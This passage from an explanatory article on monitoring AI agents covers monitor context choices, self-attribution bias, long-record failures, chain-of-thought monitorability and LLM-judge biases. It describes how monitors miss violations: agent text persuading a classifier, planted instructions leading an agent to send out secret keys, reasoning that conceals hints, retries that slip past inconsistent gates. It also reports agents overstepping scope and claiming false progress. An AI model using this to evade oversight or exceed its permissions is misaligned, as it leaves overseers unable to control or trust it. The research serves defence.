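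Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models could state whether someone else had inserted text into their response, but that this explicit recognition relied on a separate mechanism. That would fit with labels and conversation structure affecting ratings so differently. But they measured uncertainty rather than leniency, so the connection is a conjecture. Their model also responded differently to its own text when it appeared in the user's turn, where the monitors in the other study showed little leniency, so recognition alone doesn't explain the bias.

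### Short tasks and older models

The experiments by Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and mostly asked for a rating of one action. They didn't include long runs with many turns, or runs in which the software had shortened the earlier conversation, and they included few cases of a model choosing to do something seriously harmful without being pushed into it. In the same-turn tests, the actions came from runs in which the model hadn't been asked for a rating, which may have made the bias look smaller than it is in practice.

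No one seems to have published a repeat of the full comparison on models released in 2026. The closest study is Song's, which used Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song added five errors to each. Song then compared reviews using F1, a combined measure of precision and recall that is low if either one is low.

A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a single self-review scored 27.1%, and a second self-review scored 21.7%. The statistics support the fresh session's lead over the second self-review, but not its lead over the single one. Song originally reported an advantage over both, but withdrew part of that claim after finding that the records for one run couldn't be verified.

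This is weak evidence for or against self-attribution bias. Song added the errors, so the model was not reviewing mistakes it had made. Every review also ran in a new session with its own context window, so the self-reviewers may have read the history as supplied text instead of continuing the conversation that produced it.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four mid-tier models from 2024 or 2025 in their original conversations. Each model wrote a draft that broke one of its instructions, then accepted or rejected an edit that a checking program had confirmed as a fix. The models rejected 15.3% of valid fixes to their own drafts, while fresh models from other families rejected 20.4% of the same fixes. The difference could be due to chance, and with 85 drafts the study could have missed an effect of up to about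 13 percentage points.

Guey and Bougault's result doesn't necessarily contradict self-attribution bias, because their models didn't have to notice that anything was wrong. Someone had already found the fault and offered a repair. An agent could be bad at judging its own patch and still accept a specific correction from a monitor.

### What a fresh context repairs

Self-attribution bias is easier to avoid than most weaknesses in a monitor. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action and the relevant record into a new context, where the same model can act as the judge. In an online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, they added that models in the baseline format showed little systematic leniency toward their own patches compared with those of other models. A developer who uses one model as both agent and monitor can therefore remove most of this bias by having it judge actions in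 a new context.

But the new conversation doesn't give the model any new knowledge. If the agent deleted the remote branches because it misunderstood what a command does, a fresh copy of the same model will probably misunderstand it too, and a different model from the same family may share the error.

A reviewer with a fresh context can still miss many mistakes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each review 90 patches that other agents had written and that had passed a benchmark's tests. The reviewers had fresh contexts, the project's code and the ability to run their own tests. Stricter tests and later checks of the labels showed that 55 of the patches were wrong. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no combination of model and effort accepted fewer than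 45%.

Some of the acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checked. Even so, the results suggest that the AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context reflects a fairly easy task. The broken patches behind that score had failed the project's ordinary tests, whereas Shen and colleagues chose patches that had passed them. Their results also show that more effort can help a reviewer find faults, even though more reasoning didn't reliably remove the bias toward a model's own work.

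In an exploratory analysis, Opus was more likely to accept wrong patches for a bug when it remembered the bug's official fix. That memory came from training, so a fresh context can't remove it.

A fresh context also can't supply facts that were never in the record. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) ran a small pilot in which an agent repeatedly revised its work on an open-ended task. Simulated users, which the agent couldn't inspect, determined whether each revision had helped. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought no gain or made things worse. When the software used the agent's own verdicts, it accepted every change, and later changes lowered the result by 19% from its best.

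Park and Choi also tried a strong judge that read the full work, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. It rejected 38% of the real improvements, and 44% of the revisions it accepted had made things worse. The judge couldn't see how the simulated users had responded. The same judge accepted no false progress on another task, where it could tell from the work itself whether the work had succeeded.

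## How much of the agent's record should the monitor see?

A monitor with a fresh context sees only the parts of the agent's record that the developer chooses to copy into it. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) write this choice as a function, φ. The record contains the user's request *u*, the agent's past actions *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, their results *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on, and the action *a*ₖ that the agent now proposes. φ takes this record and returns the part the monitor will read. Two monitors built on the same model can reach different verdicts just because they use different versions of φ.

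Caldwell and colleagues compared five views. *P* stands for the policy, a fixed set of instructions that the monitor gets every time.

| View | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Policy only | *P*, *a*ₖ |
| Request | *P*, *u*, *a*ₖ |
| Request and actions | *P*, *u*, *a*₁ … *a*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ |
| Request, actions and summaries | the same, plus σ(*o*₁) … σ(*o*ₖ₋₁), where σ is a summary that a separate call to the monitor's model writes |
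| Everything | *P*, *a*ₖ and the whole record, including full results and the agent's reasoning |

### One deletion, five views

In one example, a user said "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name, job abc123, and proposed to delete it.

A monitor that sees only the policy and a command deleting job abc123 can recognize the deletion, but it can't tell whether anyone asked for it. It would give the same verdict whether the user had typed the job's exact name or never mentioned a job.

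The monitor can see from the request that the user wants a job cancelled but hasn't said which one. The request doesn't show whether the agent looked up "abc123" or made it up.

Once the monitor can also see the agent's past actions, it seems likely that the agent looked up abc123, because it listed the jobs first. But the monitor still can't tell how many jobs were on the list or who owns abc123. A summary of the list could answer both questions if the summarizing model kept the owners' names. The summary would also bring the job names, which other people on the cluster chose, into the monitor's context.

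The full record adds the agent's reasoning. This can show that the agent guessed, for example if it wrote that it was going by the closest name. But if the agent wrote that the job was definitely the user's, the monitor may believe it. The job's owner, the most important fact here, appears only in the last two views, which are also the only ones that include text strangers may have written.

### The request as prohibition and as permission

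Caldwell and colleagues tested the views on agents that do penetration testing, which means probing computer systems for security holes with the owner's permission. That permission has limits, such as machines the agent must not touch, and in each of the 30 tasks the most direct route to the goal crossed a limit. Agents built on five models produced 100 records containing 4,897 actions. Five professional penetration testers labeled every action after reading the full record up to that point. By majority vote, they judged that 7.7% of the actions, about 377, broke the limits.

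Eight models then judged the actions under each view. Caldwell and colleagues scored them with F1, which for precision *p* and recall *r* is

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

With the full record, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.86. Its F1 of 0.66 was the highest of any model. The experts sometimes disagreed with each other. When the researchers scored each expert against the majority of the other four, F1 averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.89, so GLM-5.2 did slightly better than the lowest-scoring expert.

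With the policy alone, the monitors caught a median of about two of the 377 violations, a recall of 0.005. Adding the request raised recall to between 0.60 and 0.94, depending on the model.

Caldwell and colleagues conclude that no policy fixed in advance can do this job, but their test makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. Under their policy, the monitor should allow an action only if the user's instruction authorizes it. In the policy-only view, the monitor couldn't see that instruction, so it had very little to enforce. It would probably have caught more with a policy that listed dangerous actions.

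Anthropic found nearly the reverse with auto mode, whose policy does contain such a list. When its engineers gave the classifier only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, it missed fewer overeager actions than any other version they describe, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The results differ because the user's request mostly supplies permission in auto mode, whereas in ScopeJudge it supplied the prohibitions, so a monitor without it forbade almost nothing.

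### More history, worse verdicts

Beyond the request, extra context helped some models and harmed others.

| View | GLM-5.2: recall, F1 | Claude Opus 4.8: recall, F1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 0%, 0.00 | 2%, 0.03 | 1%, 0.01 |
| Request | 79%, 0.53 | 94%, 0.55 | 81%, 0.55 |
| Request and actions | 87%, 0.64 | 86%, 0.59 | 43%, 0.49 |
| Request, actions and summaries | 86%, 0.64 | 86%, 0.59 | 40%, 0.48 |
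| Everything | 86%, 0.66 | 84%, 0.60 | 44%, 0.50 |

Sonnet 4.6 was far more permissive when it was given the agent's past actions. It flagged 14.7% of actions when it had only the request and 5.6% when it also had the past actions. Its precision rose from 42% to 58%, but it missed more than half of the violations. With the full record, it cost four times as much per action as with the request alone and caught about half as many violations. Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-35B also had lower recall with the full record than with the request alone.

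An ideal monitor would never do worse by seeing more, because it could ignore whatever didn't help. Sonnet 4.6 had the information it needed but used it badly, and did worse when it saw the agent's past actions. The agent's persuasive reasoning can't be the cause, because Caldwell and colleagues had removed it from that view. They don't explain the drop. One possible cause is that they replayed finished records, so a monitor with the history could see earlier violations that had apparently gone ahead, and might have treated them as precedents. A working monitor that could block actions during the run would have stopped some of those violations. Sonnet 4.6 had also produced 27 of the 100 records, and Caldwell and colleagues can't rule out that it favored its own work.

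Each combination of model and view was tested once, in one line of work and one language. GLM-5.2's rise from 0.64 to 0.66 may be noise, but a 38-point fall across 377 violations is too large to explain that way.

Caldwell and colleagues recommend GLM-5.2 with the request and past actions for a cheap gate, and Opus 4.8 with only the request where a single violation would be unacceptable. On these records, the Opus 4.8 setup would catch about 26 more violations but raise roughly 240 more false alarms.

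At launch, Anthropic's auto mode also used Sonnet 4.6 with the user's messages and the past actions. The 43% doesn't apply to auto mode, because Anthropic's classifier has a much longer prompt and a different job. That classifier caught 83% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's own small sample. Still, Anthropic's account of its alternatives doesn't mention a classifier that reads only the user's messages and the newest action, which is the view that worked best for Sonnet 4.6 in ScopeJudge.

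There are good reasons not to use that view for a coding agent. An agent can write a script in one action and run it in the next, and a monitor that sees only the second action has just a file name to judge. It also can't tell when the agent keeps trying variations of a command that the monitor has already refused.

### What auto mode and Chrome leave out

Anthropic removes the agent's own text from the record, including the descriptions that the agent attaches to its commands, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. For instance, an agent might write that the user had "implicitly approved" an action earlier, and a classifier that read this might stop checking. Anthropic also removes the results of commands, to keep out planted instructions.

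Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the results anyway. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's secret keys to an outside address "for validation", and the agent tries to do it. The classifier never sees the file, but it can still block the attempt because it sees the agent trying to send secret keys to an outside address, which the user didn't ask for.

Anthropic also tested putting the agent's messages and the results back into the record, and its classifier did worse on overeager actions. Its engineers think a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence on the verdict. They give no figures for this comparison, and their set of real overeager actions is small, so this test is weaker evidence than ScopeJudge. The two tests do agree for Claude models.

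However, the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. In the job example, it can't distinguish an identifier that the agent found in a list from one that it invented. If the list had shown that the user owned exactly one job, the deletion would have been fine, but the classifier couldn't have confirmed that. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against planted text.

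The results still must be checked, because the agent reads them and can be misled. In auto mode, a separate probe scans each result before the agent receives it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent. To succeed, planted text has to get past the probe, mislead the agent, and produce an action that the classifier approves without having read the text.

Google divides the work in Chrome in much the same way. A classifier checks every page for planted instructions while the agent works. The User Alignment Critic sees only metadata and decides whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which tries again. A variant of the critic also checks whether a new website is relevant to the task before Chrome lets the agent visit it.

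Parker writes that this design ensures that the critic "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". A page can still influence the critic indirectly, because the planning model reads the page before it proposes the action. That influence is limited to whatever fits into the metadata. The critic also can't check the action against the page. For mistakes that only the page would reveal, Chrome relies on other safeguards, such as asking the user before a purchase. Parker gives no miss or false-alarm rates for the critic, so readers can't tell how much accuracy it loses by not seeing the page.

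### Very long records

A monitor that sees more of the record also costs more to run. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that monitors' costs grow at different rates depending on what they see. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and each action and its result add 1,000 tokens to the record. A monitor that reads only the newest entry each time reads 100,000 tokens over the run. One that rereads the whole record before each action reads about five million. Caching can make the repeated text cheaper, but the gap still widens as the run gets longer.

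Monitors are also less accurate on long records. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) added 800,000 tokens of harmless activity to the start of records in which a coding agent did something dangerous. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the dangerous actions two to thirty times as often as in the original records. Martin and Roger had adjusted each model's prompt to keep false alarms below 2% on clean records but didn't measure those rates precisely, so their comparisons between record lengths are more reliable than those between models.

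Monitors did worst when the dangerous action was in the middle of the record. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the action and 100,000 after it, a monitor that didn't reason before answering caught only 5% of the dangerous actions. Opus 4.6 did much better when it reasoned. A gate avoids the worst of this problem because the action it judges is always last in the record, whereas a review after the run may have to find an action in the middle.

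Martin and Roger found two partial remedies. Calling the monitor at several points during the run helped, because the monitor could then catch an action while it was still recent. Inserting a reminder after every action helped with obvious dangers but not with subtle ones in the middle of a long record.

Long records can also make monitors too suspicious of harmless runs. *Paranoid Monitors*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that once records passed 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. It proposes having the monitor first extract the facts into a ledger and then judge the ledger. In records of more than 50,000 tokens, this raised the average difference in suspicion scores between malicious and harmless runs from about zero to more than 1.5 points. In both studies, monitors became worse at telling dangerous runs from harmless ones as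 records grew longer, though the studies seem to disagree about whether length makes monitors careless or suspicious.

Auto mode's classifier may avoid some of this because it sees only part of the record. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But 50 prompts with the results removed are probably much shorter than any text Martin and Roger tested, so the study doesn't show what happens in an overnight run.

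### The case for reading the agent's reasoning

Removing the agent's text also removes its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes while working toward an answer. This reasoning may be the best evidence of what the agent is trying to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that it can reveal an intention to misbehave that doesn't show in the outputs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the example of a model that asks a user for full access to a computer. The request could be routine, but a monitor that reads the reasoning can tell it isn't if the model has just written that it will lie to get the access.

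A real incident supports the same point. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said its reasoning monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would probably have caught the activity. This is OpenAI's own judgment of its monitor.

How much can reasoning add? Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give an upper limit. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning, *O* the output and *Y* the property the monitor is looking for, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading *Z* as well as *X*. Then

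0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)).

The term *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already has the prompt can learn about the property from the reasoning. If it is zero, reading the reasoning can't help, and if it is 0.02 in natural units, the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points. Even if it is positive, a real monitor may gain nothing, because it may misread the reasoning or misjudge the output that the reasoning leads to. Anwar and colleagues expect the second error to be more common with current models.

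The formula compares reasoning with the prompt alone, but a gate also has the proposed action. In this model, the property depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor with both would gain nothing from the reasoning. Real gates are not ideal, and a sentence of reasoning may help them by explaining what 200 lines of script do. The reasoning may also include a fact that determines whether the action is harmful but is in neither the request nor the command, such as who owns job abc123.

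OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* introduced tests of how much better a monitor does with the agent's reasoning than with its actions alone. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's model releases since GPT-5.4 Thinking have included results for monitors that read the actions, the reasoning or both. Google DeepMind publishes a similar comparison, and Anthropic compares monitors with and without access to the reasoning on one sabotage test. The tasks and measures differ too much to compare the companies.

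How much the monitor should see probably depends on what it is looking for. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave small open models a hint, and a monitor had to judge whether each model had relied on it. Seeing the model's reasoning should help a great deal with this, because the model could reach the same answer by using the hint or by solving the problem. A gate's task is usually easier, because deleting a colleague's job does the same damage whatever the agent was thinking.

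A model's reasoning can reveal little even when the model has been given a hint. Wang and colleagues gave one model logic problems with a hint and told it to conceal the hint. When they doubled its internal computation per token, the score for how well its reasoning revealed the hint fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. The decline was smaller or absent on other tasks.

Reasoning is also becoming less informative in some of the strongest models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card also reports that even monitors with the full context do significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class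 could evade the company's reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI bases this mostly on tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. Overall, it found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still finds its reasoning legible.

Training might reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that rewarding models for informative reasoning made them easier to monitor, including models whose reasoning had already degraded. No one yet knows whether the gains would survive further training.

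It is still unclear whether a gate should read the agent's reasoning, because text that might expose a bad plan might also excuse it. Davies and Bearman note that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to deceive it. They recommend that developers test for this and publish the cases in which reasoning made detection worse. Anthropic treats monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. A classifier that reads only actions can stop a dangerous command from an agent that conceals its reasons, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch an agent whose actions look harmless. Using separate monitors also keeps persuasive excuses in the reasoning from reaching the gate.

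### Who wrote it?

Auto mode's biggest reported improvement came from giving the classifier more information. Facts such as a repository's visibility and current status reduced misses on Apollo Research's attacks. Anthropic's software supplied these facts, so the agent could not describe them in a flattering way.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, shows why some facts have to come from outside the record. An assistant tells a customer a stored detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor has to decide whether the detail belongs to someone else. Xu measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean replies approved, and proves that no monitor reading a single record can exceed

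½ + ½ TV.

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if clean and leaking records are statistically identical and 1 if they never look alike. At 0, the best possible score is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A monitor that knows only that the agent listed some jobs and chose abc123 can't do much better than that, even with a stronger model, because the record would look much the same whether the job belonged to the user or to a colleague.

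In Xu's tests, monitors given the missing fact, the customer's true stored detail, scored only 68% on average. When Xu also gave them an explicit rule for comparing it with the reply, all six models scored 100%. Telling monitors to imagine what a second run would have produced left them at 50%. The models included some old ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may need less help with the comparison.

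These results suggest choosing a monitor's context by who could have written it as well as by its length. The more trustworthy parts are the developer's policy, the user's request, and facts that the software looks up itself. The agent writes its own reasoning, messages and descriptions of commands, and strangers may have written any part of the tool results. Summarizing a tool result doesn't remove a stranger's influence, and a monitor's earlier verdicts may also be wrong, since a model wrote them.

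The boundary isn't exact. A user can paste in an email from a stranger, and a repository's status includes file names that the agent may have chosen. The proposed action is also the agent's work, but the monitor has to read it. The part that will run is better evidence than a description of the action because it determines what happens.

For job abc123, the software could look up the job's owner on the cluster and pass the answer to the monitor, along with a rule against deleting other people's jobs. None of the five views in ScopeJudge includes facts looked up this way, because each only selects from what the user and the agent's run have already produced.

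## How does monitoring an agent differ from grading with an LLM judge?

A monitor that has the right facts can still misjudge them. Most evidence on how language models misjudge comes from the older practice of grading with an LLM judge. Only some of that evidence applies to monitors, because a monitor's verdict takes effect immediately and applies to a single action.

### Grading finished answers

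*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice of using an LLM as a judge and described three versions of it. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct solution. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

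GPT-4 was much worse at checking math. On ten questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials when it had no reference solution and in 3 of 20 when it had one. In at least one case, it could solve the problem when asked separately, but seeing the wrong answer misled it.

Many developers now also give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to score one by one. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored answers against this rubric, reasoned step by step and judged each pair in both orders, its agreement with human labels rose by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%. This is lower than GPT-4's 80%, partly because Soumik counted ties.

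LLM judges have improved a lot since 2023, but mostly on questions that have a right answer. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges. On preference questions from 2023, GPT-4o agreed with people 83% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, released almost two years later, agreed 85% of the time. On a benchmark of objectively correct and incorrect answers, GPT-4o scored 67% and Opus 4.6 scored 96%. Preference scores have probably stalled because people disagree about which answer is better. Monitors may have the same problem in their hardest cases, since people can also disagree about whether a vague request authorized an action.

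### Which biases carry over?

A monitor reads one proposed action and decides whether it may run, which is most like single-answer grading. Researchers have measured most judge biases by having judges compare pairs of answers, and those figures rarely apply directly to monitors.

Order bias is the clearest example. Zheng and colleagues asked judges to compare two similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 24%. In Norman and colleagues' 2026 tests, the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Soumik found almost no order bias in any model, but used pairs of identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict.

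Order also affects comparisons between agents. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that a judge comparing two agent runs preferred the first one about 60% of the time during one round of training. A gate judges only one action at a time, so it can't have this bias. But an action's position in a long record can still affect the gate's judgment, as the tests with 800,000 added tokens showed.

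Evidence on whether LLM judges prefer longer answers is mixed. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list in 21 of 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two. Norman and colleagues found practically no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. But Soumik expanded answers to almost three times their length and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer version more often than the shorter by 40 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter one. Length was nearly the only difference within Soumik's pairs, whereas in ordinary pairs, differences in quality may hide a preference for length.

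*BabelJudge* (2026) defines "trajectory-length bias" as a judge's preference for the longer run when it compares whole runs, whether or not the extra steps add anything. A gate doesn't choose between runs, so this bias doesn't apply to it. The more serious problem for a monitor is that long records make it less accurate. Xu tested monitors on records of 2 to 64 turns. Of the seven that were nearly perfect on short sessions, two did barely better than chance on long ones, a drop that their short-session scores did not predict.

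Style bias was the largest bias in Soumik's tests. Four of the five models strongly preferred answers formatted with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

This bias can affect single verdicts too. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), safety judges labeled individual replies as safe or unsafe. Changing a reply's style but not its content reversed 19.9% of one judge's verdicts and 0.4% to 3.5% of the others'. People checked 100 reversals and found that the judge was wrong in 90, though about half of the sample came from a simple keyword checker. A monitor that also reads the agent's messages is more exposed to this bias than one that reads only shell commands, which leave little room for style.

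Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs over other models'. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 a 25% higher one, but they had too little data to establish a bias. Soumik found no consistent pattern. A monitor gating an agent's actions doesn't choose between its own work and another model's. The nearest equivalent is self-attribution bias, which a fresh context mostly removes.

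Authority bias affects a monitor in almost the same way as it affects a grading judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) defines it as giving more credit to statements from authority figures regardless of the evidence. An agent's record can contain such statements, for example a note that a team lead has approved a deployment. Giving the judge tools doesn't remove the problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that one false note from a supposed expert could overturn up to 40% of a tool-using judge's correct verdicts.

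The reason a monitor writes in its log may not reveal this kind of influence. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labeled answers by author and date. Judges chose an answer more often when it was labeled as new, but often didn't mention the label in their explanations.

### One verdict at a time

Judges are also inconsistent, which matters much more for a monitor than for a grader. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. Yorke ran the test three times on one day, with the same model version and with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts between any two runs.

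The scores stayed close because the changes mostly canceled out. Between the first two runs, the verdicts on 105 prompts changed, 56 toward one model and 49 toward the other. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs ten times each and contradicted itself 6.4% of the time, but the overall winner never changed.

A developer who uses an LLM judge to find out which model is better can ignore most of the noise in its verdicts, because the comparison averages over many of them. But when a monitor checks an agent that is about to delete a user's files, the user depends on a single verdict, and averaging can't correct an error in it.

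| | Grading finished outputs | Monitoring an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| When the verdict comes | After the output is complete | Before an action (gate) or during the run (parallel observer) |
| What the judge sees | The question and one or two complete answers, sometimes with a correct solution | The proposed action and selected parts of the record, but not what the action will do |
| Can errors average out? | Random errors can, over many items, but a consistent bias can't | No, because each verdict takes effect separately |
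| Does the verdict change what is judged next? | Usually not, because the outputs already exist | Yes, because the agent reacts to it |
| What an error costs | A slightly wrong score or ranking | Lost or leaked data after a miss, or a retry or lost run after a false alarm |

A judge's verdicts can sometimes change what a model produces next, as in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, which used a judge's comparisons as rewards in training. Averages can also mislead when the models being compared are close. Yorke's three identical runs would have placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th on a leaderboard of 28.

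Yorke's inconsistent verdicts were concentrated among close calls. When the judge had called a tie in one run, the outcome changed in another run 43% of the time, compared with about 5% when it had shown a strong preference. A monitor is therefore likely to be consistent about an obvious theft of passwords and much less consistent about whether "clean up the PR" permits a force-push.

An inconsistent monitor also gives a persistent agent more chances to get a harmful action through. Suppose a monitor misses a harmful action 17% of the time, and its errors are independent. An agent that tries three times will succeed at least once 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). In practice, a monitor's errors on repeated attempts are probably related, so the increase should be smaller. For example, if a monitor always misreads a particular command, the agent will get it through on the first try and won't need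 to retry.

Asking the same judge several times can reduce the noise, but it takes many calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the judge's majority verdict over 50 trials with 95% probability. Voting recovers only the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were highly consistent from run to run despite a strong order bias in both.

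A judge may be more consistent when it answers without reasoning first. When Yorke asked for only a verdict, repeat runs disagreed on 2% to 7% of prompts, compared with 18% to 21% when the judge reasoned first. Under otherwise default settings, though, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so part of the improvement came because the judge picked a winner less often. Auto mode's fast stage also answers without reasoning, but it has to choose yes or no. Anthropic doesn't report how often either stage gives a different answer on a repeat run.

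### Two judges, nine languages

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, compared how LLM judges and people assessed records of agents at work. The network is a group of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies. Two models acted as agents with simulated tools, and two others judged them on 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages.

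Some tasks asked for something harmful, some hid a harmful instruction in a tool's output, and some were harmless but easy to handle unsafely. The judges read the whole record of each run, including the agent's reasoning, and decided whether the run passed. Depending on the language, the larger judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of runs and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

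These rates are worse than they look. Averaged over the languages, people passed about 46% of one agent's runs and 23% of the other's, so a judge that marked every run as a failure without reading it would have disagreed with them on roughly 35% of runs. Each judge disagreed with people at least that often in its worst language.

The judges tended to be more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as benign. In others, the agent started a malicious task, then stopped to ask for clarification. People failed these runs because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed them because it hadn't finished.

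A gate with the same leniency would miss harmful actions. In the half-finished tasks, it would have to judge the agent's first harmful step without knowing that the agent was about to stop. But instructions can make a judge strict, as they do in auto mode's fast stage.

One judge noted that an agent had begun a harmful task, then recorded the outcome as an "outright refusal". Software that acts on the verdict would have treated this run as safe. The organizers also had to rewrite the judges' prompt, because the first version described only ways to fail and some successful runs matched those descriptions.

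The exact percentages are uncertain because each agent attempted each task only once per language, translation errors broke some of the tools, and the annotators sometimes disagreed about what counted as harm. A run could also fail because the agent refused a harmless task, which a gate doesn't have to catch. But the problem with languages also appears outside this exercise. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested six judges on about 350 safety prompts in six languages and found them inconsistent with themselves and with one another.

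### Checking a monitor against people

To validate a monitor, a developer has people label a set of actions and compares their labels with the monitor's verdicts. The rate of agreement is almost useless as a measure of a monitor, although it is the obvious one to use.

Take a monitor with the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode at launch, 83% recall and 0.4% false alarms, and assume that one action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor blocks 83 of them. It also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 83 of its 483 blocks, or about 17%, are justified. (The monitor's miss rate is also 17%, but this is a coincidence.)

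This monitor makes the right decision on 99.6% of actions. A monitor that approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time. Cohen's κ (kappa), a measure that corrects for chance agreement, exposes the difference:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The monitor that approves everything has a κ of 0, and the working monitor has a κ of about 0.28. Norman and colleagues recommend κ for LLM judges as well. On the preference questions from 2023, κ was 34 to 41 points lower than plain agreement for every judge, though some of that gap is probably because their agreement figures exclude ties.

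κ still combines two errors with very different costs, and it changes with the base rate. Recall and the false-alarm rate are more useful when a developer reports them separately, because anyone can then work out the precision for their own agent. If one action in 100 is harmful, 68% of this monitor's blocks are justified. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, 2% are.

The range of 9% to 30% around auto mode's miss rate is a Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for a proportion from a small sample. With nine misses in 52 actions (*p̂* = 9/52, *n* = 52) and *z* = 1.96, it is

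[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

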